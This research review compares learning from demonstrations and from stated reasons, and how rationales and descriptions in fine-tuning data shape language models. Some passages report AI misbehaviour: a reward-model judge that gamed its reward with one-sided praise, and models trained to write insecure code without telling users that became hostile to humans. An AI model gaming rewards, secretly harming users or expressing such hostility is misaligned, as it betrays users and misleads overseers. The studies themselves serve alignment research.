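The main evidence against teaching in words comes from *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), which paired people online to play a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects. Circles earned points, squares lost them and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle or square was worth. Learners could see the shapes and colours but not the point values. After each of the ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched.

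Some teachers saw the points with the shapes and colours, while others saw only the points. The table gives the average final scores of the 164 pairs.

| Teaching method | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59, and those who could see the points scored 168. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see what the learner saw. Words worked as well as demonstrations when the teacher could see it, but were no better than having no teacher when the teacher couldn't.

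This is because teachers who saw the features wrote messages like "pink is high positive", which applies in every round. Teachers who saw only points couldn't refer to colour, so they wrote messages like "top left corner is the best", which no longer applies once the objects change. Demonstrations avoid this problem because the learner can see the colour and shape of whatever the teacher picks up, even if the teacher can't.

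The result shows a limit of teaching by reasons more than a failure of it, since most of the teachers who failed could not give a reason. The limit is serious because experts often know which option is good without being able to name the features that make it good. In such cases, showing is safer than explaining.

The two groups also learned different things, despite their similar scores of 100 and 98. The objects they collected in the last three rounds suggest that learners who had watched demonstrations put more weight on circles of any colour, while only those whose teachers could describe the features gave proper weight to the most valuable combination of shape and colour. Many of these teachers named the best objects immediately but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

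### When words do better

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, suspected that the advantage of words depends on how complicated the lesson is. They used a similar game with eight kinds of object, which were blue or pink, square or triangular, and filled or hollow. In the easiest version, one feature decided whether an object was good. In a harder version, it depended on a combination of two features, so the good objects might be "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The hardest version had an even more complicated rule. After ten rounds, the learners said which of the eight kinds were good.

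Among 208 pairs, those who taught in words passed on more of the rule, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Under the combined rule, for example, half of the good objects are pink and half are filled, so neither colour nor filling alone predicts whether an object is good. A teacher can state the combination in one phrase, but a learner who only watches has to think of it. Learners who watched tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

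A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the features from some teachers. This made teaching in words much less effective but did not badly affect teaching by demonstration, which confirms the earlier result with a larger sample. Learners in every group had mostly grasped the easiest rule by the end, but even with that rule, pairs whose teacher used words without seeing the features earned fewer points along the way than pairs who used demonstrations.

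All these games tested learners on new arrangements of familiar objects under an unchanged rule. No learner had to apply the rule to a new shape or colour, which is where a description should have its largest advantage.

### Teachers that invent their own code

Telling might have an advantage over showing only because English already has words like "pink" and "hollow". In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed this existing vocabulary by replacing the people with neural networks that shared no language at the start.

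The teacher network knew how much each colour and shape was worth. The student network had to pick the most valuable of three objects, but the teacher did not know which three. In the main comparison, one kind of teacher could send ten symbols from a set of 80, which had no meaning until the two networks developed a use for them. The other kind could send two demonstrations, each showing the right pick from some set of three objects. Yu and colleagues trained teacher and student together, then tested them on new assignments of values to colours and shapes.

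With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations did better on the unseen assignments. Only 36 assignments are possible, and the networks that used symbols had fitted their code too closely to the ones they trained on. With four or more of each, symbols did better. As the number rose to six, success with symbols fell only slightly, while success with demonstrations kept falling.

Symbols also worked better than demonstrations when the teacher had little experience. When the networks had trained on only 5% of the assignments, students did far better with symbols than with demonstrations, which left them no better than chance. The symbol teachers examined at this level used only two messages in total. With so few, a message can't list exact values, so it has to be a rough description, more like "red and blue are good". Part of the gap may instead come from mistakes in the demonstrations,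 since they were taken from the teacher's own play and a poorly trained teacher probably made some.

So the advantage of telling doesn't require words inherited from human culture, though it may still require a shared code. These networks had 128,000 games to develop one, and both could represent every colour and shape, so they were in the same position as the human teachers who could see the features.

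### What explaining can cost

People also give reasons to themselves. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) proposed that explaining leads learners to look for patterns that unify what they have seen, which usually helps them in new situations. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) looked for cases where this tendency would do harm.

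In one experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so a learner could memorise that the red one was a Dax. The categories also followed a pattern, with Daxes suited to cold climates and Kezes to warm ones. After each answer, some people had to explain why the vehicle belonged to its category, and the rest said aloud whatever they were thinking.

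For half of the participants, two of the ten vehicles in every round broke the pattern, and only the colours were reliable. Of the people who explained, 52% never completed a perfect round in 15 attempts, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. With or without exceptions, explaining improved people's knowledge of the climate features and worsened their knowledge of the colours.

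The same thing happened when 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Explaining led to more mistakes if the patterns had exceptions and made no clear difference if they didn't.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the test. Someone who had learned the climate pattern would probably be right about most vehicles in a new colour, while someone who had memorised the ten colours would have to guess. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems did better on analogous problems than people who memorised them, but remembered the original examples less well. Overgeneralising is most dangerous when the exceptions are rare and harmful, like a single deadly species among the spotted mushrooms. A teacher who knows about that species can mention it, which is an advantage of giving learners a reason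 over asking them to find their own.

### From people to machines

Some of these results depend on what the teaching contains, so they should hold for any learner. Advice about the top left corner is useless to a robot once the objects have changed, and a machine can't work out the right switch from a fact about the device that has no bearing on the switches.

How people take in a reason is less likely to carry over to language models. The boys who read about the rock in the lake already knew English and had looked into water before, and they could work out where to aim before they fired. A language model that has the same explanation in its prompt is in a roughly similar position, but a model fine-tuned on the explanation is not, because that training only makes the words more probable, which may or may not change how the model behaves. Experiments on people are therefore better evidence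 for giving a model reasons when it has to act than for training it on reasons beforehand.

Human memory also affects the results. Kieras and Bovair suggest that their model group did better after a week partly because people could reconstruct steps they had forgotten. A program that stores ten procedures exactly doesn't need to reconstruct them, though it would still need some account of how the device works when none of the ten fitted. Similarly, a large network might learn the climate pattern and memorise the ten colours as well, and so avoid the explainers' disadvantage.

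The experiments with hidden features may be the most relevant to people who train machines. A developer can tell a model that honesty matters, but can't directly see which features of a situation the model connects with the word "honesty". The developer is worse off than the teachers who saw only points, because those teachers knew that they couldn't see the colours.

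## Language models trained on answers with and without rationales

A pretrained language model has learned what "spotted" means, so it could use a reason that the simulated agents would first have had to decode. It may also have learned the reason already, in which case training on it would add nothing. Researchers have mostly used tasks with right answers to test whether rationales help. They fine-tune one copy of a model on answers alone and another on the same answers with rationales. The copy trained with rationales often does no better, and the result depends heavily on how the rationales are included in training.

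### Long rationales crowd out short answers

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of adding rationales, using 34 Chinese datasets that covered 11 kinds of task, such as judging whether a writer supports or opposes something. Another language model, given the right answers, wrote about 250,000 rationales.

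Two of the methods put the rationale in the same response as the answer, either before or after it. A third, "Mix", turned each question into two training examples, one with the answer and one with the rationale. This method built on 2023 work by Hsieh and colleagues, who had a small model learn answers and rationales as separate tasks. "Align" used the same pairs of examples as Mix but calculated the loss for answers and rationales separately.

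On the kinds of task the models had trained on, only Align consistently beat training on answers alone. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) averaged 88.5 after training on answers alone, 88.8 with Align, 87.0 with Mix, 84.4 with the rationale after the answer and 80.0 with the rationale before it.

Shi and colleagues' explanation is mostly about how the loss is averaged. Training normally averages it over all the tokens in a batch. If an answer takes two tokens and its rationale takes 98, the answer gets only 2% of the weight, so training does little to correct it when it is wrong. Align averages the loss over answers and rationales separately, then adds the two averages, so both count equally whatever their length. When Shi and colleagues varied the weights, equal weights worked best.

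They also trained models on all but one kind of task and tested them on the one left out. The table shows averages over the four kinds of task with results for both tests.

| Model size (parameters) | Test | Answers only | Align | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Familiar kinds of task | 68.8 | 73.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 billion | Unseen kinds of task | 35.8 | 43.9 | 8.1 |
| 7 billion | Familiar kinds of task | 87.0 | 87.3 | 0.3 |
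| 7 billion | Unseen kinds of task | 73.2 | 74.3 | 1.1 |

At both sizes, rationales helped more on unseen kinds of task than on familiar ones, as we would expect if reasons mattered most there. This evidence is modest, because the models had more room to improve on unseen tasks and those results come from single training runs. The larger model scored 62.0 on the unseen tasks before any of this training. Training on other tasks added 11 points, and the rationales added about one more.

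Align's benefit came from training on the rationales, not from writing them at test time. When the Align models wrote out their reasoning before answering, scores on familiar tasks dropped by 11.5 points for the smallest model and 3.7 for the largest. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's extra mistakes were misreadings of the text, not errors of logic. These tasks usually depend on one key passage, and a model that analyses the whole text has more chances to misread something.

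### Earlier attempts

Hase and Bansal had earlier found no gain from explanations on three existing datasets. One of these was e-SNLI, released in 2018, a large set of sentence pairs in which people had explained why one sentence did or didn't follow from the other.

Hase and Bansal's artificial task, where explanations did help, tested only familiar kinds of case. Each case was a list of 20 numbers, labelled according to whether one particular number appeared more often than another. A code at the start of the list determined which numbers to compare, and the explanation gave the code's meaning. The test used the same 500 codes as the training. Hase and Bansal also made a second pair of numbers vary together with the pair that mattered, to see whether explanations would direct the model to the right pair. They did so only in a narrow set of situations, whereas agents in the odd-one-out task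 reliably followed whichever feature their explanations mentioned.

The results improved once large language models could write rationales in bulk. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, cite a 2023 experiment in which a small model learned from rationales written by GPT-3. Its accuracy rose by an average of 12.4% on three sets of commonsense questions.

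### Copying a rule, or earning a reward with it

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses a story in which Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte. While Noor is busy, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor will still pour from the pitcher, because Noor believes it contains oat milk. Language models often correctly identify what a character believes but fail to use this when they predict what the character will do.

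Oh and colleagues had a larger model write an if-then rule for each story, linking what the character believes to what the character will do. They then trained five models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in several ways. Some learned by imitation, and others by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes the better-than-average ones more probable. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five models and four sets of questions.

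| Training | What the model writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 45.5% |
| None | Rule, then answer | 52.4% |
| Imitation | Answer | 66.7% |
| Imitation | Rule, then answer | 61.4% |
| GRPO | Free-form reasoning, then answer | 67.0% |
| GRPO | Rule, then answer | 74.2% |

Learning to imitate the rules therefore lowered accuracy by about five points compared with learning the answers alone. Oh and colleagues suspect that training favoured producing the rule over getting the answer right. They calculated the loss over the rule and the answer together, so the models may have learned the rules at the expense of the answers, as in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. The effect varied by question set. Accuracy fell by 13 points on one set but rose by 1.5 points on BigToM, which tests the link between belief and action.

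GRPO rewarded the models for writing rules that led to right answers. A right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and the correct format was worth half a point either way. The reward did not check whether the rule was true, so some of the gain could have come from writing something short and structured. Oh and colleagues tested this on one set of questions by asking the free-form models to keep their reasoning short. The models that wrote rules still did better at every size.

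Oh and colleagues also put the rules into the prompt of a different model, GPT-4o-mini. Rules from the three larger models raised its accuracy, with one exception, while rules from the two smallest lowered it. Those two models had mostly done better with rules than with free-form reasoning, so a rule can help the model that wrote it and still lower another model's accuracy. The benefit from the larger models' rules is hard to interpret, because a rule such as "if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, Noor will use it" nearly states the answer. The test stories also came from the same collections as the training stories, so the results cover only familiar kinds of case.

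### Judges that must give the right reasons

A reward model judges other models' responses, and its verdicts serve as rewards in their training. Some reward models write reasons before giving a verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, examined whether such a model gives the same reasons as human experts. In one of their cases, a user asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips. Response A never mentioned the name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred response B, but o3 found three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini found none and praised B's emoji and clear labels.

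Wang and colleagues define a judge's rationale consistency as the share of the experts' reasons that the judge also gives. A language model matches the reasons, pairing each of the judge's with at most one of the experts'. They trained one judge with a reward for correct verdicts only. For another, they multiplied this reward by a score for matching the experts' reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earned nothing. The training data covered general conversation, programming, science and several languages. A separate test covered creative writing and used different human annotators.

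| Training | Rationale consistency, familiar domains | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.05% | 23.85% |
| Reward for verdicts | 21.08% | 16.77% |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 37.18% | 25.26% |

Training with reasons raised rationale consistency by 12.13 points in the familiar domains but by only 1.4 in creative writing, so very little of the improvement carried over on this measure. The judge trained on reasons scored 16.1 points higher than the judge trained on verdicts alone in the familiar domains and 8.5 points higher in creative writing. Most of the gap in creative writing arose because the consistency of the judge trained on verdicts alone fell.

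Rewarding judges for their reasons also improved their verdicts on new tests. Across two separate benchmarks for judges, average accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters and from 80.3% to 84.6% for one with 30 billion. This difference was not visible in training, where judges with and without the reward for reasons earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts. The results are good evidence that reasons can improve behaviour beyond the training examples. However, the judges rewarded for reasons also had far more human input to learn from, because each example gave them several expert reasons as well as a single verdict.

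The judge trained on verdicts alone had learned an easier way to earn its reward. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62%. For the judge also rewarded for its reasons, this share was below 0.1%. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but that judge's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

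### Does the content of a rationale matter?

Even when rationales help, the reasons in them may not be the cause. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing anything before the answer gives it more computation. Researchers have tried to separate this effect from other possible benefits by damaging the rationales in particular ways.

| Possible source of the benefit | How a rationale would help | What should work as well |
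|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | The model has more steps before it must answer | Meaningless filler before the answer |
| Extra training signal | Learning to predict the words improves the network's weights | A rationale after the answer |
| Format | A regular pattern leads up to the answer | A well-formed rationale from another question |
| Meaning | The reasons link this question to its answer | Nothing that breaks the link |

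Wadhwa and colleagues tested several of these possibilities on three small models and three sets of everyday reasoning questions. One question was whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale was that bodybuilders are usually stronger. The table gives average accuracy over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
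| Rationale, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 72.0% |
| Answer, then 15 key words from the rationale | 74.2% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 64.8% |

Models did best when trained with the rationale after the answer, even though they could stop before writing it at test time. So the benefit came through training, not from extra computation before the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried putting filler tokens before the answer with one of the models. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 of them, then levelled off and eventually fell, and it never matched the accuracy with real rationales.

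Scrambling the words of a rationale made almost no difference when the rationale came after the answer. The choice of words did matter, because words that were merely similar to the answer gave no benefit. A scrambled rationale still connects "bodybuilders" with "strength" and "faster", and a model could learn from those connections.

These results conflict with those of Shi and colleagues, who found that a rationale after the answer lowered scores. Wadhwa and colleagues' rationales averaged only 36 tokens, which may have limited the crowding out, and their questions required knowledge that a rationale could supply. No one has tested whether either difference explains the conflict. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested only familiar kinds of questions.

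### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and used traces unrelated to the question. They trained language models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Some models learned from the path alone, while others first had to write a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. The trace lists each cell the algorithm considers, with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left.

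For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but had a trace from a different maze. Such a trace can't rule out wrong answers in the way learning theory describes. The table shows how often the models found a valid path, by the kind of maze they had trained on. "Tree" mazes have no loops, and "open" mazes have walls placed at random. None of the models trained on the third kind, "cave" mazes.

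| Trained on | Training text | Tree mazes | Open mazes | Cave mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree mazes | Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Tree mazes | Correct trace, then path | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tree mazes | Swapped trace, then path | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Open mazes | Correct trace, then path | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Open mazes | Swapped trace, then path | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

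Irrelevant traces worked at least as well as correct ones here, and far better than no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also conclude that models with swapped traces generalise better, but the figures support a weaker claim. Among models trained on open mazes, those with swapped traces scored 33 points higher on both the familiar open mazes and the unseen cave mazes, so they were simply better at finding paths. With either kind of trace, models trained on tree mazes almost always failed on open ones.

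A further experiment suggests that the format of the traces matters. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy fell when a few traces were swapped, but recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. A model seems to learn well from traces that are always relevant or always irrelevant, and badly from a mixture. This may also explain why Wadhwa and colleagues' scrambled rationales did so much harm when placed before the answer, since a random word order gives the model no pattern to learn.

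Extra computation or extra training signal could also explain the results. A trace from another maze still shows which cells are next to each other and how distances add up, which is useful to a network that starts with no such knowledge. *Position* (2025) argues against calling such traces "reasoning", but its claim is only about whether people can interpret them, so they could still carry information the model can use.

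Irrelevant text has not worked in other settings. Lampinen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from predicting random explanations, and replacing a robot's reasons with meaningless tokens lowered its success rate. The maze models had 500,000 examples of a single task whose correct paths are easy to check but hard to learn without intermediate text, and they did not need rationales to identify the task. The content of a rationale should matter most when the training answers fit more than one rule, which was not the case in either the maze experiment or the question-answering experiment.

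### Worked solutions and the reuse of a new rule

Rationales can also leave a model less able to use what it has learned, even when it does well on practice questions. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, taught a model with 2 billion parameters two invented rules about a fictional battery. Under one of them, the usable charge falls as the current rises:

usable charge = nominal charge × (1 − *k* × √(current / reference current))

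Suppose the nominal charge is 15 ampere-hours, *k* is 1/6 and the reference current is 4 amperes. At 16 amperes, the usable charge is 15 × (1 − 2/6) = 10 ampere-hours. Fifteen minutes at that current uses 4 ampere-hours, or 40% of the usable charge.

The model wrote two sets of training texts. It could see a sheet with the rules for both sets, and for the second it also saw a worked solution to each question. Xu kept the texts with correct final answers and trained a copy of the model on each set, without the sheet or the solutions. Both copies learned from rationales, but only the first copy's rationales were written while the model worked out the answers for itself.

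Practice questions involved a single period of constant current. In the harder test, the model had to apply a rule twice. For example, if a question had two periods with different currents, the model had to recalculate the usable charge for the second period. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Test | Sheet only | Sheet and worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Practised kind of question, new values | 87.5% | 87.5% |
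| Rule used twice, new values | 58.3% | 23.6% |
| Rule used twice, familiar values | 59.0% | 34.7% |
| The same, with more training on worked-solution texts | 59.0% | 42.7% |

A developer who tested the two copies only on the kind of question they had practised would have seen no difference between them. On the harder questions with new values, the copy trained on worked-solution texts did less than half as well as the other copy.

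Part of this gap comes from unequal amounts of training. Texts written with a worked solution were shorter, so the same number of passes through them gave the model less to learn from. In the last row of the table, ten passes instead of six roughly correct for this, and a gap of 16 points remains. But when Xu generated a second pair of training sets, the gap after the same correction was 6 points, with an uncertainty range from −6 to 19. The direction was the same each time, but the size of the effect is uncertain once both copies have had a similar amount of training.

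Features of the training texts may explain the harm. Those written with a worked solution had fewer signs of deliberation, such as "wait" or "maybe", and often stated that a result matched the solution. After training on them, the model referred to a solution or sheet in about 80% of its answers, although it had been given neither. Xu doesn't establish that any of these features caused the harm.

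Xu cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues that found similar damage. A model trained on reasoning it had written to reach an answer it was shown scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics test than when it was trained on reasoning written without the answer. When the model could see the answer but wasn't told to reach it, the loss was only about one point. Seeing the answer may therefore do less harm than reasoning backwards from it. But in another study Xu cites, adding a worked answer to a source article raised accuracy on new facts from 75% to 89%.

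### Rationales as temporary hints

A model can also use a worked solution without learning to copy it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, RGPO, that shows the model part of a solution only when the model gets stuck.

The model first tries each problem several times without help. If every attempt fails, the next round of training reveals the first part of the reference solution as a hint, and further failures reveal more. Once the model succeeds unaided, the method starts to withdraw the hint. The model never trains on the text of the reference solution. Instead, it uses the hint to write its own solution, which the method keeps only if it scores higher than all the unaided attempts. The method then trains the model to produce the kept solution from the original problem, without the hint.

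This addresses a weakness of GRPO. If all the responses to a problem are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Let *p* be the chance that an unaided attempt succeeds and *s* the chance that an attempt with a hint succeeds. With four attempts of each kind, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ × (1 − *s*)⁴

If *p* is 1% and *s* is 30%, this comes to 77%. Eight unaided attempts would give only 8%.

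Phan and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the reference solutions contained systematic errors. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight types of decision. The table shows accuracy on new hard problems without hints.

| Use of the reference solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 0.0% |
| Imitate it during reinforcement learning | 12.8% |
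| Show all of it throughout training | 1% |
| Temporary hints, keeping only improved solutions | 99.5% |

The model learned the reference's errors by imitating it. Showing the model the whole solution let it copy the final answer, so it did no better than guessing when the solution was removed. When Phan and colleagues removed the check that kept only improved solutions, the result was about as bad as with imitation. A flawed rationale can therefore be very useful if something else verifies the answers it leads to. This is easy to do in mathematics and much harder in areas without right answers, such as the creative writing that Wang and colleagues studied.

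They also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and on science and general knowledge, which were not part of this training. LUFFY and CHORD are earlier methods that combine reinforcement learning with imitation of expert solutions.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 28.3% |
| GRPO | 19.7% | 28.3% |
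| LUFFY | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| CHORD | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| RGPO | 26.8% | 32.2% |

The two methods that imitated expert solutions made the model better at mathematics but worse at other subjects than it was before any of this training. RGPO improved both. The solutions were about mathematics, so the model can't have learned much about the other subjects from them. Its improvement in those subjects more likely came from getting better at working through questions in general than from understanding any particular reason.

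## Fine-tuning language models on descriptions instead of examples

The models in those experiments were given correct answers as well as rationales. Since 2023, researchers have also tested whether a model fine-tuned only on a statement, such as "spotted ones are good", acts on it in new situations.

### A chatbot that the model has only read about

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and wrote a one-sentence description of each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on these sentences and then prompted it to reply as one of the chatbots. A prompt might name Pangolin and ask, in English, about the weather, without mentioning German. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies, and the model had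 to answer without writing out any reasoning.

After training on 300 copies of each sentence, the model behaved correctly in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues attributed this difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 different phrasings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. They left open why paraphrases help. One possible reason is that a model can learn a repeated sentence as a fixed string of words, while different phrasings share little except their meaning.

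Larger models did better, partly because they were also better at the tasks when the prompt spelled them out. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, but they mostly failed to act on it. Combining information was harder still: the best model got 9% right when the prompt mentioned only the company that made a chatbot, and separate documents linked the company to the chatbot and the chatbot to its task.

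Even a weak tendency to act on a description can matter if later training rewards it. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review received up to one point, and writing in German received ten. The prompt didn't mention German. Models previously trained on documents about Pangolin were writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while models whose documents left Pangolin out never received the bonus. After this training, the first group also tended to write in German when the prompt named a different chatbot.

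### When descriptions and examples disagree

A description is most valuable when it corrects a wrong impression from the examples, but the examples then work against it. Meinke and Evans (2023) set up such a conflict in *Tell, don't show*. They trained Meta's Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant gives advice about objects, such as a broken chair, but refuses to give advice about the body, such as how to treat an infected ear. Other training documents said that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that never came up in the conversations.

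Meinke and Evans measured how much these statements shifted the log-odds of starting a reply with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". The average shift was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94), which is a real effect but too small to be useful. It multiplies the odds by *e*^0.58, or about 1.8, so a 1% chance of answering becomes slightly less than 2% (they report 3%).

To compare models of different sizes, they used profiles of teachers. In some runs, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, and in others it was the reverse. Separate statements described the teachers in some other country as nearly all women or nearly all men. When a country's statement contradicted the pattern, the profiles alone would lead a model to give the stated gender roughly a 20% chance. The last column of the table shows what each shift would do to that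 chance. A model that fully followed the statements would raise it to about 90%.

| Model | Parameters | Shift in log-odds | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

Increasing GPT-3's size more than 400-fold less than doubled the effect, and the much smaller Llama-2 models showed a larger effect. The models weren't just matching words, since the largest GPT-3 model still shifted by 0.35 when the statements avoided the words "male" and "female", and by 0.31 when the prompt named a country's capital instead of the country.

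### Later models need practice in using what they read

Those models are now very old. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) used newer ones, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They generated short programs that do arithmetic on whole numbers and tested whether a model could run a program after seeing only its code in training. The test prompt identified the program but didn't include its code.

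Before the models could learn to run a program from its code alone, they had to train on 100 other programs, using both the code and worked examples of running it. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters then trained on only the code of 100 new programs and ran them correctly 37% of the time. Either step alone produced little or nothing. The first step seems to teach the model how a program's code relates to what the model should do when running it.

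For a model that had practised, training on one program's code worked about as well as training on 100 examples of running it. This comparison doesn't count the training used for practice. The models also learned better from code than from English descriptions of the same programs, though the difference was smaller for larger models. They were still less reliable than when the code was in the prompt.

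Cook and colleagues also tested whether a description can correct for misleading examples. They trained GPT-4o on ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Most of the training examples used the same few shifts, and a model trained only on these examples did worse on other shifts. A model trained on the cipher's code performed more evenly across shifts, and a model trained on both the code and the skewed examples did best. Adding the code therefore helped in a way that adding more examples with the same skew would not have.

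But neither a program nor the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" includes reasons for the behaviour it describes. These experiments show that models can act on what they have read, an ability they would need in order to learn from reasons given in documents.

### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared putting information in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with fine-tuning the model on the same information. Most of their tests used invented words so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. For example, if femp are more dangerous than glon, then glon must be less dangerous than femp. Similarly, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff must be yomp.

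The difference was largest on an existing set of statements about fictional celebrities. A model might learn that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, then be given the film and have to pick its director from a list of names. The model was nearly always right when the statements were in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on them it was nearly always wrong, which is worse than guessing. The wrong options included names that had come at the end of other training sentences, and the model chose those instead.

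This may be because fine-tuning on "Daphne Barrington directed the film" makes the film more probable after the name, but does not directly make the name more probable after the film. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it in either direction.

Fine-tuning did less badly in a larger invented world with 110 categories and many connected facts. The model got some reversals right, perhaps because it could reach the answer through other facts. For example, a model trained on the fact that birds include eagles may also have been trained on the fact that eagles have wings, which connects eagles back to birds. When the training documents gave only one fact about a category, the model had difficulty drawing further conclusions, whether the documents were in the prompt or the fine-tuning data.

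Lampinen and colleagues found a remedy that combines both methods. They put the training documents in a prompt and asked a model to write out what followed from them, including reversals and conclusions that combined several documents. Then they fine-tuned on the original text plus these inferences, which added no new facts but made the existing ones easier to use. The fine-tuned model often did better than one with all the documents in its prompt.

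This suggests that a developer who wants to teach a principle through documents should spell out its consequences as well as restate it in different words. But this makes it harder to tell what the model has learned, because each situation the documents work through is one where the model no longer has to apply the principle for itself.

Prompting doesn't always work better than fine-tuning. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some deductions with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. A model may also discount claims in its prompt. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) found that recent models acted on a claim about their situation much more often if they had also trained on documents supporting it.

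Lampinen and colleagues also observed that when their documents stated the same fact in several ways, the model learned more if each sentence was a separate training example. They suspect that a model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text has already made predictable. The same effect may explain how a stated reason can change what a model learns from an example.

### A security class changes the lesson

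In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by expressing hostility to humans, which they called emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned.

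The two models learned from identical behaviour, and only the stated purpose differed. Giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user fits both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm people". When a teacher has asked for the code, the second rule is no longer needed to explain the behaviour.

Two groups turned this effect into a training method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt for one model and a line about capitals for another, then left these lines out at test time. Each model had learned the trait that its added line didn't mention. The first answered in English, often in capitals, and the second answered in Spanish without capitals.

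Tan and colleagues did the same with insecure code, using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. When tested without this prompt, the model showed far less broad misbehaviour than one trained in the ordinary way, though it still wrote insecure code. They also reduced the broad misbehaviour with a more specific prompt, telling the model that the code it writes often has a subtle error. When they reworded this second prompt to mention code but not errors, it had no such effect.

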